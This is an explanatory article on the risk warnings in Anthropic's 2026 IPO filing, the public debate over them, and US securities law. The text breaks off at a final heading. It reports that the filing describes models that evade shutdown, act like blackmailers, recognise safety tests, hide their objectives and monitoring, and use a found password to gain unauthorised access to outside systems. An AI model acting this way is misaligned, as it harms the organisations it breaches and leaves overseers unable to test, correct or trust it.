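# The debate over the risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing

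## The share sale and the documents behind the debate

Anthropic is a San Francisco AI company best known for Claude, a family of AI models that write text and computer code and carry out tasks for users. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026. In its 26 October filing for the sale, the company warned buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Companies that sell shares always list risks, but usually risks to the company itself. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), observed that few public companies, if any, had told investors that their own technology might cause human extinction.

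Some readers called the warning worthless, some called it advertising, and some asked why buyers of shares should be the ones to weigh such a risk. Following the argument requires some background on the company, the documents a share sale requires, and the events of the weeks before.

### The company and who controls it

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2021 to start their own company. Huamani (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic has pitched itself ever since as the more responsible and safety-minded of the leading AI developers. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders likewise write that they started the company in large part "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible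 harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic presents even the share sale as a step toward reducing those dangers.

Worry about AI is therefore not new at the company. Dario Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Much of the dispute over the warning arises because people who hold such views have set out to build the technology anyway.

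Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also matters to the debate. The directors of this type of for-profit company must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors must also consider the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

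The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees, separate from the shareholders, that elects some of Anthropic's directors and can remove them. These directors are to form a majority of the board. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial stake in the company and to bring expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Through the Founder LLC, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not elect.

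### What a company must file

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which anyone can trade them on a stock exchange. In the United States, the company must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. The S-1 includes the prospectus, in which the company describes its business, finances and risks to potential buyers.

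A risk factor is something listed in the prospectus that could make the investment lose value. Anthropic's list includes both human extinction and difficulty keeping key staff. By Ortutay's count, the risk factors fill 93 of the document's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for the share sale of SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns an AI developer.

SEC staff review the registration statement, and the company may not sell any shares until the agency declares the statement effective. But the cover of the S-1 says that no regulator has approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate, and telling buyers otherwise is a criminal offence.

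### From the confidential draft to the first trade

US rules let a company submit a draft registration statement to the SEC confidentially. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had done so, which gave it the option of going public once the SEC finished its review. The risk disclosures were still confidential at that stage, according to MLex's *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026).

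Days later the company published a blog post suggesting that the world might benefit from slowing AI development, if developers elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce the terms. According to Bloomberg's report on the post, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics had "long accused" Anthropic of "doom marketing". The phrase loosely describes warnings of catastrophe that work as advertising, whether or not the speaker means them to. The report is dated 13 June, so the suspicion predates the public filing by at least four months.

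On 28 September, Reuters described a draft of the prospectus that it had reviewed. The draft already included the sentence about existential risks. Risk factors took up roughly 80 of the 261 pages in the main body, compared with 48 for the description of the business. Anthropic declined to comment, and for the next four weeks most people knew the text only through press reports.

The public S-1 followed on 26 October. Anthropic (2026) announced that it would list its shares on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT but had not yet decided how many to sell or at what price. Companies usually amend a filing at this stage several times. Anthropic's 2 November amendment still left both figures blank, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Told Bankers IPO Pricing Figures Were Inaccurate, Reuters Reports* (2026). Bankers had meanwhile received a copy with a range of $70 to $80 a share, which the company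 later called inaccurate. A new filing on 10 November gave the official range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026).

On 18 November the SEC declared the registration statement effective, and Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share, above the top of the range. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares offered, and existing shareholders sold the rest. Trading began on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described the sum raised as the largest by any company in an IPO. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) gave the final total as 1,127,000,000 shares, including 147 million that the underwriters (the banks that handle the sale) had taken up under an option.

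According to the pricing notice, Anthropic made the offering "only by means of a prospectus", which is standard wording. The prospectus contained the risk factors, so they were part of the offer whether or not investors read them.

### Why the warning drew such attention

The S-1 became public seven weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had made extinction risk a widely discussed subject. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In early September he announced on X that he was leaving. (Huamani dates the announcement to Tuesday the 8th; Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, dates it to the Monday.) He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence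 means AI that far exceeds human abilities.

Coxon thought that staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, whereas staff at Anthropic understood it well but felt they had to be first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so later.

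The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Events that summer help explain the attention. OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Coxon had expected to be accused of marketing. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, and he pointed out to Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He still held a stake in OpenAI.

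Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over AI safety since 2023. This time, a senior person who was staying at the company publicly agreed with the warning. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger replied, adding that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author who criticised the posts, quotes the full reply, which includes an admission that is arguably more awkward for the company than the estimate. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Stanciuc (2026),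 in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, gave that admission as much prominence as the agreement with Coxon.

The 10% figure is one employee's judgement, and the post contains no calculation to support it. Other researchers are also concerned. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan also cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Those questions set no deadline, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers a single decade, so his is considerably more alarming.

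All this happened while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares. Nolan pointed out at the time that each would have to disclose its risks in an S-1, including "perhaps existential ones". A day later, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) speculated about how Anthropic's lawyers for the listing, Wilson Sonsini, would phrase "we might cause the end of civilization", and offered its own versions. When Reuters described Anthropic's draft at the end of the month, it mentioned the warning alongside Hubinger's estimate and Coxon's departure. Reuters saw the draft as it stood in late September, so its report doesn't establish whether the lawyers wrote the warning before or after Coxon resigned.

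### Four questions in one word

Much of the argument since then has been about whether the warning is meaningful. That is really four questions, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the others. For example, an investor can still learn something from a statement that lawyers wrote purely to avoid lawsuits, and a company can believe every word of a warning and still be free to ignore it.

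The warning informs readers if it teaches them something new about the danger or the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and doubted that it did. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that existential risk comes up only briefly and that the company was downplaying the danger "quite a lot".

Critics drawing on Newport have questioned whether the people who run Anthropic believe the warning. They borrow his term "doom trolling", which describes AI companies announcing grave dangers from products they keep building.

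Marcus Schuler, at the technology news site Implicator, objected for a different reason, which was that nothing obliges Anthropic to act on what it has written. The question here is whether anyone outside the company could force it to change course or penalise it for carrying on.

The warning about extinction appears in a prospectus, which a company writes for people who may buy its shares, but extinction would affect everyone. Commentators in Lianhe Zaobao, a Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore, asked why investors should be the ones to judge such a risk.

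## What the warnings say and what they leave out

Most readers encountered Anthropic's warning as a six-word phrase, "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the full 61-word sentence from the filing. The rest of the sentence weakens the warning considerably.

### The sentence on extinction

Anthropic presents the possibility that AI could destroy humanity as a concern people have raised, not as a fact or the company's own view. It writes that "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and also lists regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. The concerns are about "sufficiently advanced AI systems", but the sentence does not define "sufficiently" or mention Claude.

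Anthropic warns that such systems could endanger humanity "if not developed, deployed, and operated with appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures". It says the danger would be greatest if people misused, copied or weaponised them, or let them "operate with a high degree of autonomy".

News reports left out much of this. According to the summary above the ABC News story, Anthropic warned about "its products", and Nolan refers to the technology the company sells. Readers can fairly infer that the warning covers Anthropic's products, since the company sells advanced AI and is working on more advanced AI, but the sentence in the filing does not state this.

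The first condition suggests that a careful developer could avoid the danger, but other passages in the filing are less reassuring. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It reports that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could help people develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It writes that AI systems in general are becoming capable of "taking consequential actions with less human oversight". It also says that its own models write a growing share of its code and, in a passage Nolan quotes, "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research".

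By Anthropic's own account, incomplete safeguards, potential for misuse and growing autonomy already exist to some degree. The remaining condition is a sufficiently advanced system, which the company is working to build. An investor who reads only the sentence on extinction will not learn this.

The extinction warning is also easy to miss. The risk factors begin on page 26 and, according to Carpenter (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, end on page 120. The section headings in Mowshowitz's commentary appear to follow the order of the filing. Among the headings on risk factors, "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" comes after those on computing power, staff, customers and competitors. If the order matches, Anthropic placed the extinction warning after many ordinary commercial risks.

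### The other warnings about AI

Risk factors normally describe things that may happen, but several of Anthropic's describe things that have happened. These are more informative because outsiders can check whether an event took place, whereas almost nothing could disprove a claim that something may happen.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company tells investors that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and have tried to avoid being shut down. The September draft had similar language. Reuters' account of that draft, relayed by the Chinese news site Phoenix in *一边准备上市，一边警告AI可能危及人类* (凤凰网, 2026), says that models *may* do these things and may also withhold or manipulate information. Both reports paraphrase, so the difference between "have" and "may" may be the reporters' rather than Anthropic's.

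Other warnings concern how well Anthropic can assess its models. Developers test a model before release by putting it in artificial situations and watching what it does. In the September draft, Anthropic admitted that a model may realise it is in a safety test, which would seriously limit what developers can learn from the test. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test may behave differently elsewhere. 凤凰网 reports a warning that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training. The company may discover them only after release, and this has already led to serious safety incidents.

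Nolan found a related admission in the October filing. Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Mills raises a simpler problem, which is that models working on their own may act faster than human reviewers can follow.

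These passages are more useful for judging the danger than the sentence on extinction. If a model can recognise a test and hide its aims, good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. That also weakens the company's own assurances, which rely on the same tests.

Anthropic also warns that AI is speeding up its own development. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. Models help to build better models, which then help more. Carpenter, a political blogger, quotes page 28 of the filing, where Anthropic writes that a flaw in its current models could "propagate into the next versions" and compound in ways that are hard to detect or fix. Anthropic also writes there that it may not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". Ortutay quotes a further warning that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

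This warning is in tension with the rest of the prospectus, because investors are buying into a plan whose success would bring on one of the dangers in the risk section. Mowshowitz identifies recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it. Mills notes the company's admission that its success depends in large part on building the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures.

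"Even if our own models do not cause such harm", Anthropic warns, a serious accident involving any frontier AI, the most advanced kind, could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Anthropic's shareholders therefore bear some of the risk that OpenAI, Google and other developers create.

Few passages indicate how large the harm might be, and the clearest is about insurance. Anthropic writes that the losses from a catastrophic accident might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could pay. Harm on that scale is far short of extinction, but investors can see from the warning that the loss could exceed anything the company could cover.

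### What changed in November

Anthropic revised the filing twice in about two weeks after publishing it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, mainly updated the accounts to the end of September. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, also found new text among the risk factors about the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own framework of safety rules. Anthropic's internal estimates suggested that the company "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to Rijo's summary, meeting that definition could trigger extra safety rules.

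This is a stronger statement than the passage on page 28 of the October filing, where the company warned that it might notice acceleration too late. A week later, the company thought acceleration might be about to happen. The word "imminently" is also the closest any of these warnings comes to giving a date.

In its second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic moved an existing risk factor to the top of the list. The risk factor's title had warned that the company's models may act in unexpected, misaligned or autonomous ways, and Anthropic changed it to say that they have done so. Anthropic also added to the risk factor an account of a model that used a password it had found to gain administrator access to an outside organisation's system. 梁 (2026) compared the two amendments for the Chinese business site Huxiu in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了* (roughly, "Anthropic's latest prospectus changed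 in ten places and reads even more like a horror novel").

梁 treats the incident as an addition. It may have been new to that risk factor, but Mills had already reported the same episode, including the password, from the October version of the filing. The November change made the incident much harder to overlook.

It is unclear why Anthropic made the change. Rijo notes that companies often amend a filing to answer comments from SEC staff, so the new order could reflect a regulator's request as easily as the company's own view of what matters most. The change therefore does not prove growing alarm inside Anthropic. Anthropic also offers reassurance in the risk factor, writing that in each incident a single model was working alone, and that its investigation found no model coordinating with others, pursuing goals outside its task or trying to evade oversight. But 梁 points out that the same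 paragraph includes a warning that models may evade evaluation and monitoring.

The 10 November version also changes some terminology. In late September the US president ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order does not bind Anthropic, but the company mostly adopted the new terms, so "agentic AI" became "agentic SI". "AI" still appears in places, and Anthropic notes on page 30 that it uses the terms interchangeably.

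The new vocabulary is confusing for anyone who knows the usual meaning of "superintelligence." It blurs the difference between today's systems and "sufficiently advanced" ones, which the extinction warning depends on.

### What the length shows

Much of the early coverage was about the size of the risk section. The reported figures look inconsistent, partly because they describe different documents and partly because people counted different things. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, adds a total word count for the October filing, so readers can compare proportions as well as sizes.

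| Document | Length of the risk factors | Share of the whole | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's September draft | about 80 of 261 pages (main body) | 31% | Reuters, via 凤凰网 |
| Anthropic's S-1, 26 October | 93 of 335 pages | 28% | Ortutay |
| Anthropic's S-1, 26 October | about 69,800 of 240,000 words | 29% | Mills; total from Chakravorti |
| SpaceX's prospectus | about 38 of 277 pages (main body) | 14% | Reuters, via 凤凰网 |
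| Quantinuum's IPO filing | about 50,400 words | not given | Mills |
| Meta's IPO filing | about 15,600 words | not given | Mills |

Other page counts for the October document range from roughly 300 to Carpenter's 409, probably because only some people included the financial statements and attachments. In the table, the warnings' share of the document hardly changed between September and October, so these figures are no evidence that Anthropic expanded the warnings relative to the rest of the document after Coxon's resignation drew attention to them.

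The comparisons show that Anthropic had far more to tell investors than most companies. Its risk section is about four and a half times as long as Meta's and takes up twice as large a share of the document as SpaceX's. But length is a poor guide to how much of the text is about danger to humanity. Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which raise no comparable fear of extinction, and its risk section is nearly three-quarters as long as Anthropic's. A new technology, a complicated business and cautious lawyers can also make a risk section long.

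Much of Anthropic's section is similarly ordinary. It covers the company's enormous commitments to buy computing power, its dependence on a few large customers, local opposition to data centres and a legal fight with the Pentagon. A Chinese summary of the October filing, 虎嗅's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), counts only nine risk items on safety. Six of them concern AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and recursive self-improvement. The sentence on extinction makes up less than a thousandth of the section's words.

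Length can even make a warning less likely to be read. Mowshowitz describes filings of this type as mostly repetitive boilerplate that no one will read, although he thinks the important parts still deserve attention. People noticed the extinction sentence because Reuters had picked it out of the draft a month before the public filing.

### Played down or talked up

Mowshowitz and Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at MIT Technology Review, both read the filing with suspicion but reached nearly opposite conclusions.

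Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger. He writes that existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice" and that the company treats most alignment problems as prosaic, meaning ordinary engineering trouble. He thinks Anthropic did this because it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

The text on extinction supports him. "Concerns have been raised" is passive, and it attributes the worry to other people or to unnamed colleagues. Someone who reads of concerns "within our organization" might picture a few anxious employees, but the chief executive shares those concerns. None of the warnings above is as plain as Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

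Mowshowitz's argument is weaker for harms that stop short of extinction. Anthropic describes some of these in its own voice, rather than reporting anyone's concerns. It warns of "a risk" that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Carpenter found a statement on page 186, outside the risk section, that misaligned AI "could corrupt institutional decision-making or cause large-scale harm through autonomous actions". A company determined to sound normal would probably have cut that statement. Mowshowitz was also writing on 28 October, before Anthropic put its models' misbehaviour at the top of the list.

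In his essay "Will the real Anthropic please stand up", published on the day of the filing, Heaven complains that the company overstates the danger. He describes Anthropic's public messaging as a master class in narrative capture, meaning that the company has got other people to see AI through its own story. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the essay in English, and the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) published a full translation, *Anthropic，以“救世主”为名粉饰万亿野心* (2026).

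Heaven argues that Anthropic presents its technology as mysterious and dangerous, often using themes from science fiction, and its arrival as inevitable. He says the company also insists that it alone can be trusted to control what is coming. Because nobody knows what the future holds, he argues, people cling to whoever describes it confidently. This makes Anthropic look indispensable, and Heaven asks which investor would not want a part in it. He does not claim that Anthropic's predictions are false.

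Some of the filing fits this reading very well. In one passage Heaven quotes, Anthropic asks prospective shareholders to treat the investment as a chance to take part in something greater than a transaction. It calls the emergence of machine intelligence one of the landmark moments in human history. But Heaven's other main examples come from speeches rather than the filing. In one, co-founder Jack Clark told an International Monetary Fund meeting that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips its makers, had already begun.

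The risk section is harder to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic alone can be trusted. In it, the company concedes that people have got around its safeguards, that it may become worse at measuring alignment and that its models may improve faster than its safety measures. These are odd admissions for a company making that claim, unless candour is itself the selling point, as critics who call the warnings marketing maintain.

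Heaven also says that, by Anthropic's own account, the company's commercial success depends partly on whether it can save the world from what it is making. Mills reports a more conventional admission, that success depends in large part on building the best models and that this goal could conflict with safety.

Heaven also overreads one risk factor. Anthropic warns that its approach to whether models have feelings or moral status may bring it extra scrutiny. It also warns that it may restrict how it develops, deploys or modifies models beyond what the law requires, which could hurt its business. Heaven takes this to mean that it could be a problem if Claude suddenly woke up. But the passage is about controversy and self-imposed limits, and it would make sense even if no model ever felt anything.

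Mowshowitz's reading is the better account of the warnings themselves, and it is consistent with most of what Heaven noticed. A company that wants to claim a great mission and still look like a normal business would write grandly to its prospective shareholders and guardedly in its risk factors, and Anthropic did both.

### What is missing

The extinction warning gives no probability or date, although Anthropic can be very exact about money. In the 10 November amendment, according to 梁, it told investors that each $1 change in the share price would change its net proceeds by nearly $800 million. It also put its commitments to pay for computing power at $900.9 billion.

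Leaving out a probability is defensible, because Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates are personal judgements and a number in a prospectus might look like a measurement. But someone who puts the risk at one in a million could have written the same warning as someone who puts it at one in four, so it cannot help investors value the shares or members of the public decide how worried to be.

The lack of a figure for safety spending is harder to excuse, since a company can count what it spends. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic wrote in the September draft that the returns on its safety investments were uncertain, but did not disclose the amount. Earlier that month it had reported that safety work took up roughly 6% of its research computing power in one sample week in July. That figure covers only one week and leaves out salaries, but an annual figure of the same kind would have let investors see whether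 safety work was keeping pace with the rest of the company's research.

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that the prospectus covers how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out a larger subject, the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. The prospectus mentions catastrophe, job losses and rogue AI, but as risks to the company. It also warns that Anthropic's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

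The wording of the warnings mostly supports him. For instance, Anthropic warns that flaws could spread from one generation of models to the next, and the consequence it names is that its ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely affected". The warnings take this form because a risk factor is meant to tell investors how they could lose money. The form becomes absurd when the risk is extinction, because no shareholders would be left to bear the loss. The passage on page 186 is a partial exception because it describes harm to society itself. Anthropic writes there that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order".

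Chakravorti compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he built with the charity Oxfam. The register includes harms that people have already suffered, such as a fraud-detection algorithm in the Netherlands that wrongly flagged people and a doctor in Poland whose skills declined through reliance on AI. He found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", setting out among other things who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He has an interest in this, since his own register would be the obvious model. But the gap he found is real, and the harms it concerns, unlike extinction, are already documented.

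## What securities law requires of a risk warning

Lawyers add standard text, or boilerplate, to a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits. Fear of lawsuits probably shaped Anthropic's risk section too, so its warning about human extinction is easy to dismiss as boilerplate. But US securities law also penalises some kinds of vagueness, and it puts far more pressure on what Anthropic wrote about past incidents than on what it wrote about extinction.

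### The rule that asks for risk factors

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's rules on what a filing must contain, requires companies to disclose risk factors. According to the January 2025 text in FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*, a company must discuss the "material factors" that make an investment in it "speculative or risky". It must give each risk its own heading, write in plain English and explain concisely how the risk affects the company or its shares. The SEC discourages risks that could apply to any company and requires any that are included to go at the end. A section longer than 15 pages, such as Anthropic's at about 90, also needs a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the filing.

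In 2020, the SEC replaced the words "most significant" with "material". According to the National Law Review, the SEC expected the change to make risk warnings more tailored to each company, and possibly shorter.

Item 105 is also why Anthropic's warnings describe catastrophe as a risk to the company's business. Chakravorti's complaint that the filing neglects harms to everyone else is therefore mostly an objection to the rule.

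It is hard to say whether extinction is "material". In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court called a fact material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, the court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the probability of the event must be weighed against its size. A 10% chance of losing everything easily passes that test, as would a much smaller chance. But extinction would also wipe out the value of government bonds, gold and every rival's shares, so avoiding Anthropic's shares would not protect an investor. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), published seven weeks before the filing, says a line about human extinction would be "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error", and competent lawyers could argue for either.

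Anthropic's lawyers had a practical reason to include a warning. If the prospectus had left the subject out, any shareholder who later lost money because of an AI accident could have quoted Amodei's and Hubinger's public estimates against the company. Those estimates made some version of the warning close to unavoidable, so its presence in the filing is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Their earlier public statements are better evidence, because no securities rule required them.

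The sentence is not necessarily boilerplate, meaning text copied from one filing to the next. Reuters found few, if any, precedents for it, although Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have also spoken publicly about the danger of extinction. The law evidently leaves companies some choice.

### What a misleading prospectus costs

Buyers can enforce these rules by suing under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a false statement of material fact, or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. They can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the statement and the underwriters. Everyone except the company can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Buyers need not prove that the company meant to deceive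 anyone.

If Anthropic had concealed an incident, and the shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $73 when it became public, buyers could claim up to $10 a share. Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares, so the claims could reach about $11 billion, minus whatever part of the fall the company could trace to other causes. Lawyers for the company and the banks therefore have good reason to check every factual sentence in the risk section.

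The best argument for taking a prospectus more seriously than a blog post is that a company can be held liable for what it says in a prospectus. State of AI argues that for five years, talk of existential risk had almost no downside for Anthropic and helped its brand, whereas a risk factor is a legal statement "made under liability" to people deciding whether to buy. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, made a related point to Ortutay, praising the "level of transparency" that US exchanges demand of companies.

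The argument holds for the factual admissions but much less for the sentence on extinction, because a court could test very little of it. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside the company and elsewhere, which is true if a single employee has raised them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can create liability if the speaker does not really hold it, or if omitting certain facts makes it misleading. If Anthropic had written "we believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity" or "we believe the danger is remote", it would have exposed its own belief to that test, but it reported other people's concerns instead.

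Buyers must also bring a Section 11 suit within one year of when they discovered the problem or should have discovered it, and no more than three years after the offering, which for Anthropic's sale means November 2029 at the latest. Buyers can use Section 11 to hold Anthropic liable for what it told them about its models in 2026, but Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, and the law can do little about a forecast that might prove wrong in 2034.

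### Why warning is cheap

Warnings can also protect companies from liability. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which judges developed before Congress took up the subject, a hopeful forecast does not mislead investors if specific cautions accompany it. A well-known example is a federal appeals court's 1993 ruling on bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus had said the owners believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. It didn't, and the bondholders sued. They lost because the prospectus had also described the stiff competition, the casino's lack of operating history and other reasons the forecast might fail. The court added that a general warning that the investment was risky would ordinarily not have been enough.

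The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a similar protection, a statutory safe harbour for forecasts that come with meaningful cautions, but it excludes statements made in connection with an IPO. Anthropic therefore had only the judge-made version to rely on in November, which is one more reason for a company going public to warn at length. According to a Lexis Practice Advisor guide for lawyers, risk factors help a company defend itself in court if they are "correctly drafted and utilized".

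A caution has to match the forecast it protects, so the protection is narrower than critics sometimes suppose. In a passage that ABC News quotes, Anthropic predicts that abundant AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy". If that prediction fails because customers lose interest, the company will need its warnings about customers and competition, and a warning about extinction will not help. The warnings about dangerous AI protect Anthropic's statements about safety, such as its claim that it has safeguards meant to detect and block misuse.

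Shareholders also have almost no reason to sue a company for warning too much, since they lose nothing when a disaster it described never happens. But if Anthropic fails to describe a disaster that does happen, it may owe them billions, so a lawyer will add a warning whether or not anyone at the company worries about the danger. The warnings did not visibly hurt the sale either, since Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had announced. Readers can therefore tell little from the presence of a warning, or from a long list of them, about how likely the company thinks each danger is or which ones matter.

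### When "could" misleads

The incentive reverses once something has gone wrong, because of two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

The first concerned Google's parent company, Alphabet. In March 2018 Google discovered a bug in its social network, Google+, that had left users' private data open to outside developers for about three years. Alphabet did not mention the bug in its next two quarterly reports. It said there that its risk factors, which included a general warning about security and privacy problems, had not materially changed. In 2021 the court allowed shareholders to sue, reasoning that a warning that something might happen can mislead if the company knows it already has. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

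Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to users' data could harm its business. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on its users without permission. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to the business, which had not yet happened. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 2023, though one of the three judges dissented and read the warning much as Facebook did. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. The SEC had fined Facebook $100 million in 2019 over similar wording.

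Both rulings allowed shareholders to try to prove that the companies had misled investors, but neither found that they had. Other courts are more lenient. In a 2015 case against the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit held that investors cannot sue over such warnings merely because a company wrote "may" where "are" would have been accurate. But Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so its lawyers have to plan for the Ninth Circuit's view. Both Ninth Circuit rulings also arose under a law that requires investors to show intent or recklessness. Section 11 requires neither, so a careless "could" is legally riskier in an IPO prospectus than in an annual report.

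A risk warning that was accurate when first published can later become misleading. For example, an AI company might write in February, "Our models could gain unauthorised access to other organisations' systems." If no model has done so, the sentence is accurate, and it helps the company if one does so later. Suppose a model then breaks into another organisation's system during a test in March, and the company repeats the sentence in April. The sentence is still literally true, but most readers would take it to mean that no model had done this. In the Ninth Circuit, the company has exposed itself to a lawsuit if the incident would have mattered to investors. It can fix the problem by writing, "Our models have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and could do so again."

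| When the company writes it | Wording | What a reader would infer | Legal position in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any incident | "could gain access" | It has not happened | Protects the company |
| After an incident | "could gain access" | It has not happened | May mislead investors |
| After an incident | "have gained access, and could again" | It has happened | Protects the company |

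Where a risk had already materialised, Anthropic's October filing mostly said so. The company admitted that people had already got around its safeguards. According to Mills, it also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In November, Anthropic retitled one risk factor to describe what its models have done rather than what they may do, as a lawyer who had read the Facebook ruling would have recommended.

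One passage is less direct. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that bad actors "have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks using AI's capabilities". The past tense is right, but the sentence does not identify whose AI the attackers used. Anthropic had reported in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign. Naming the model would have given investors more information.

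The rulings put pressure on what a company writes about the smaller incidents that might precede a catastrophe. They can never force it to strengthen a warning about extinction, because no one would be alive to complain that the company wrote "could" about something that had already happened.

### The changes the SEC is considering

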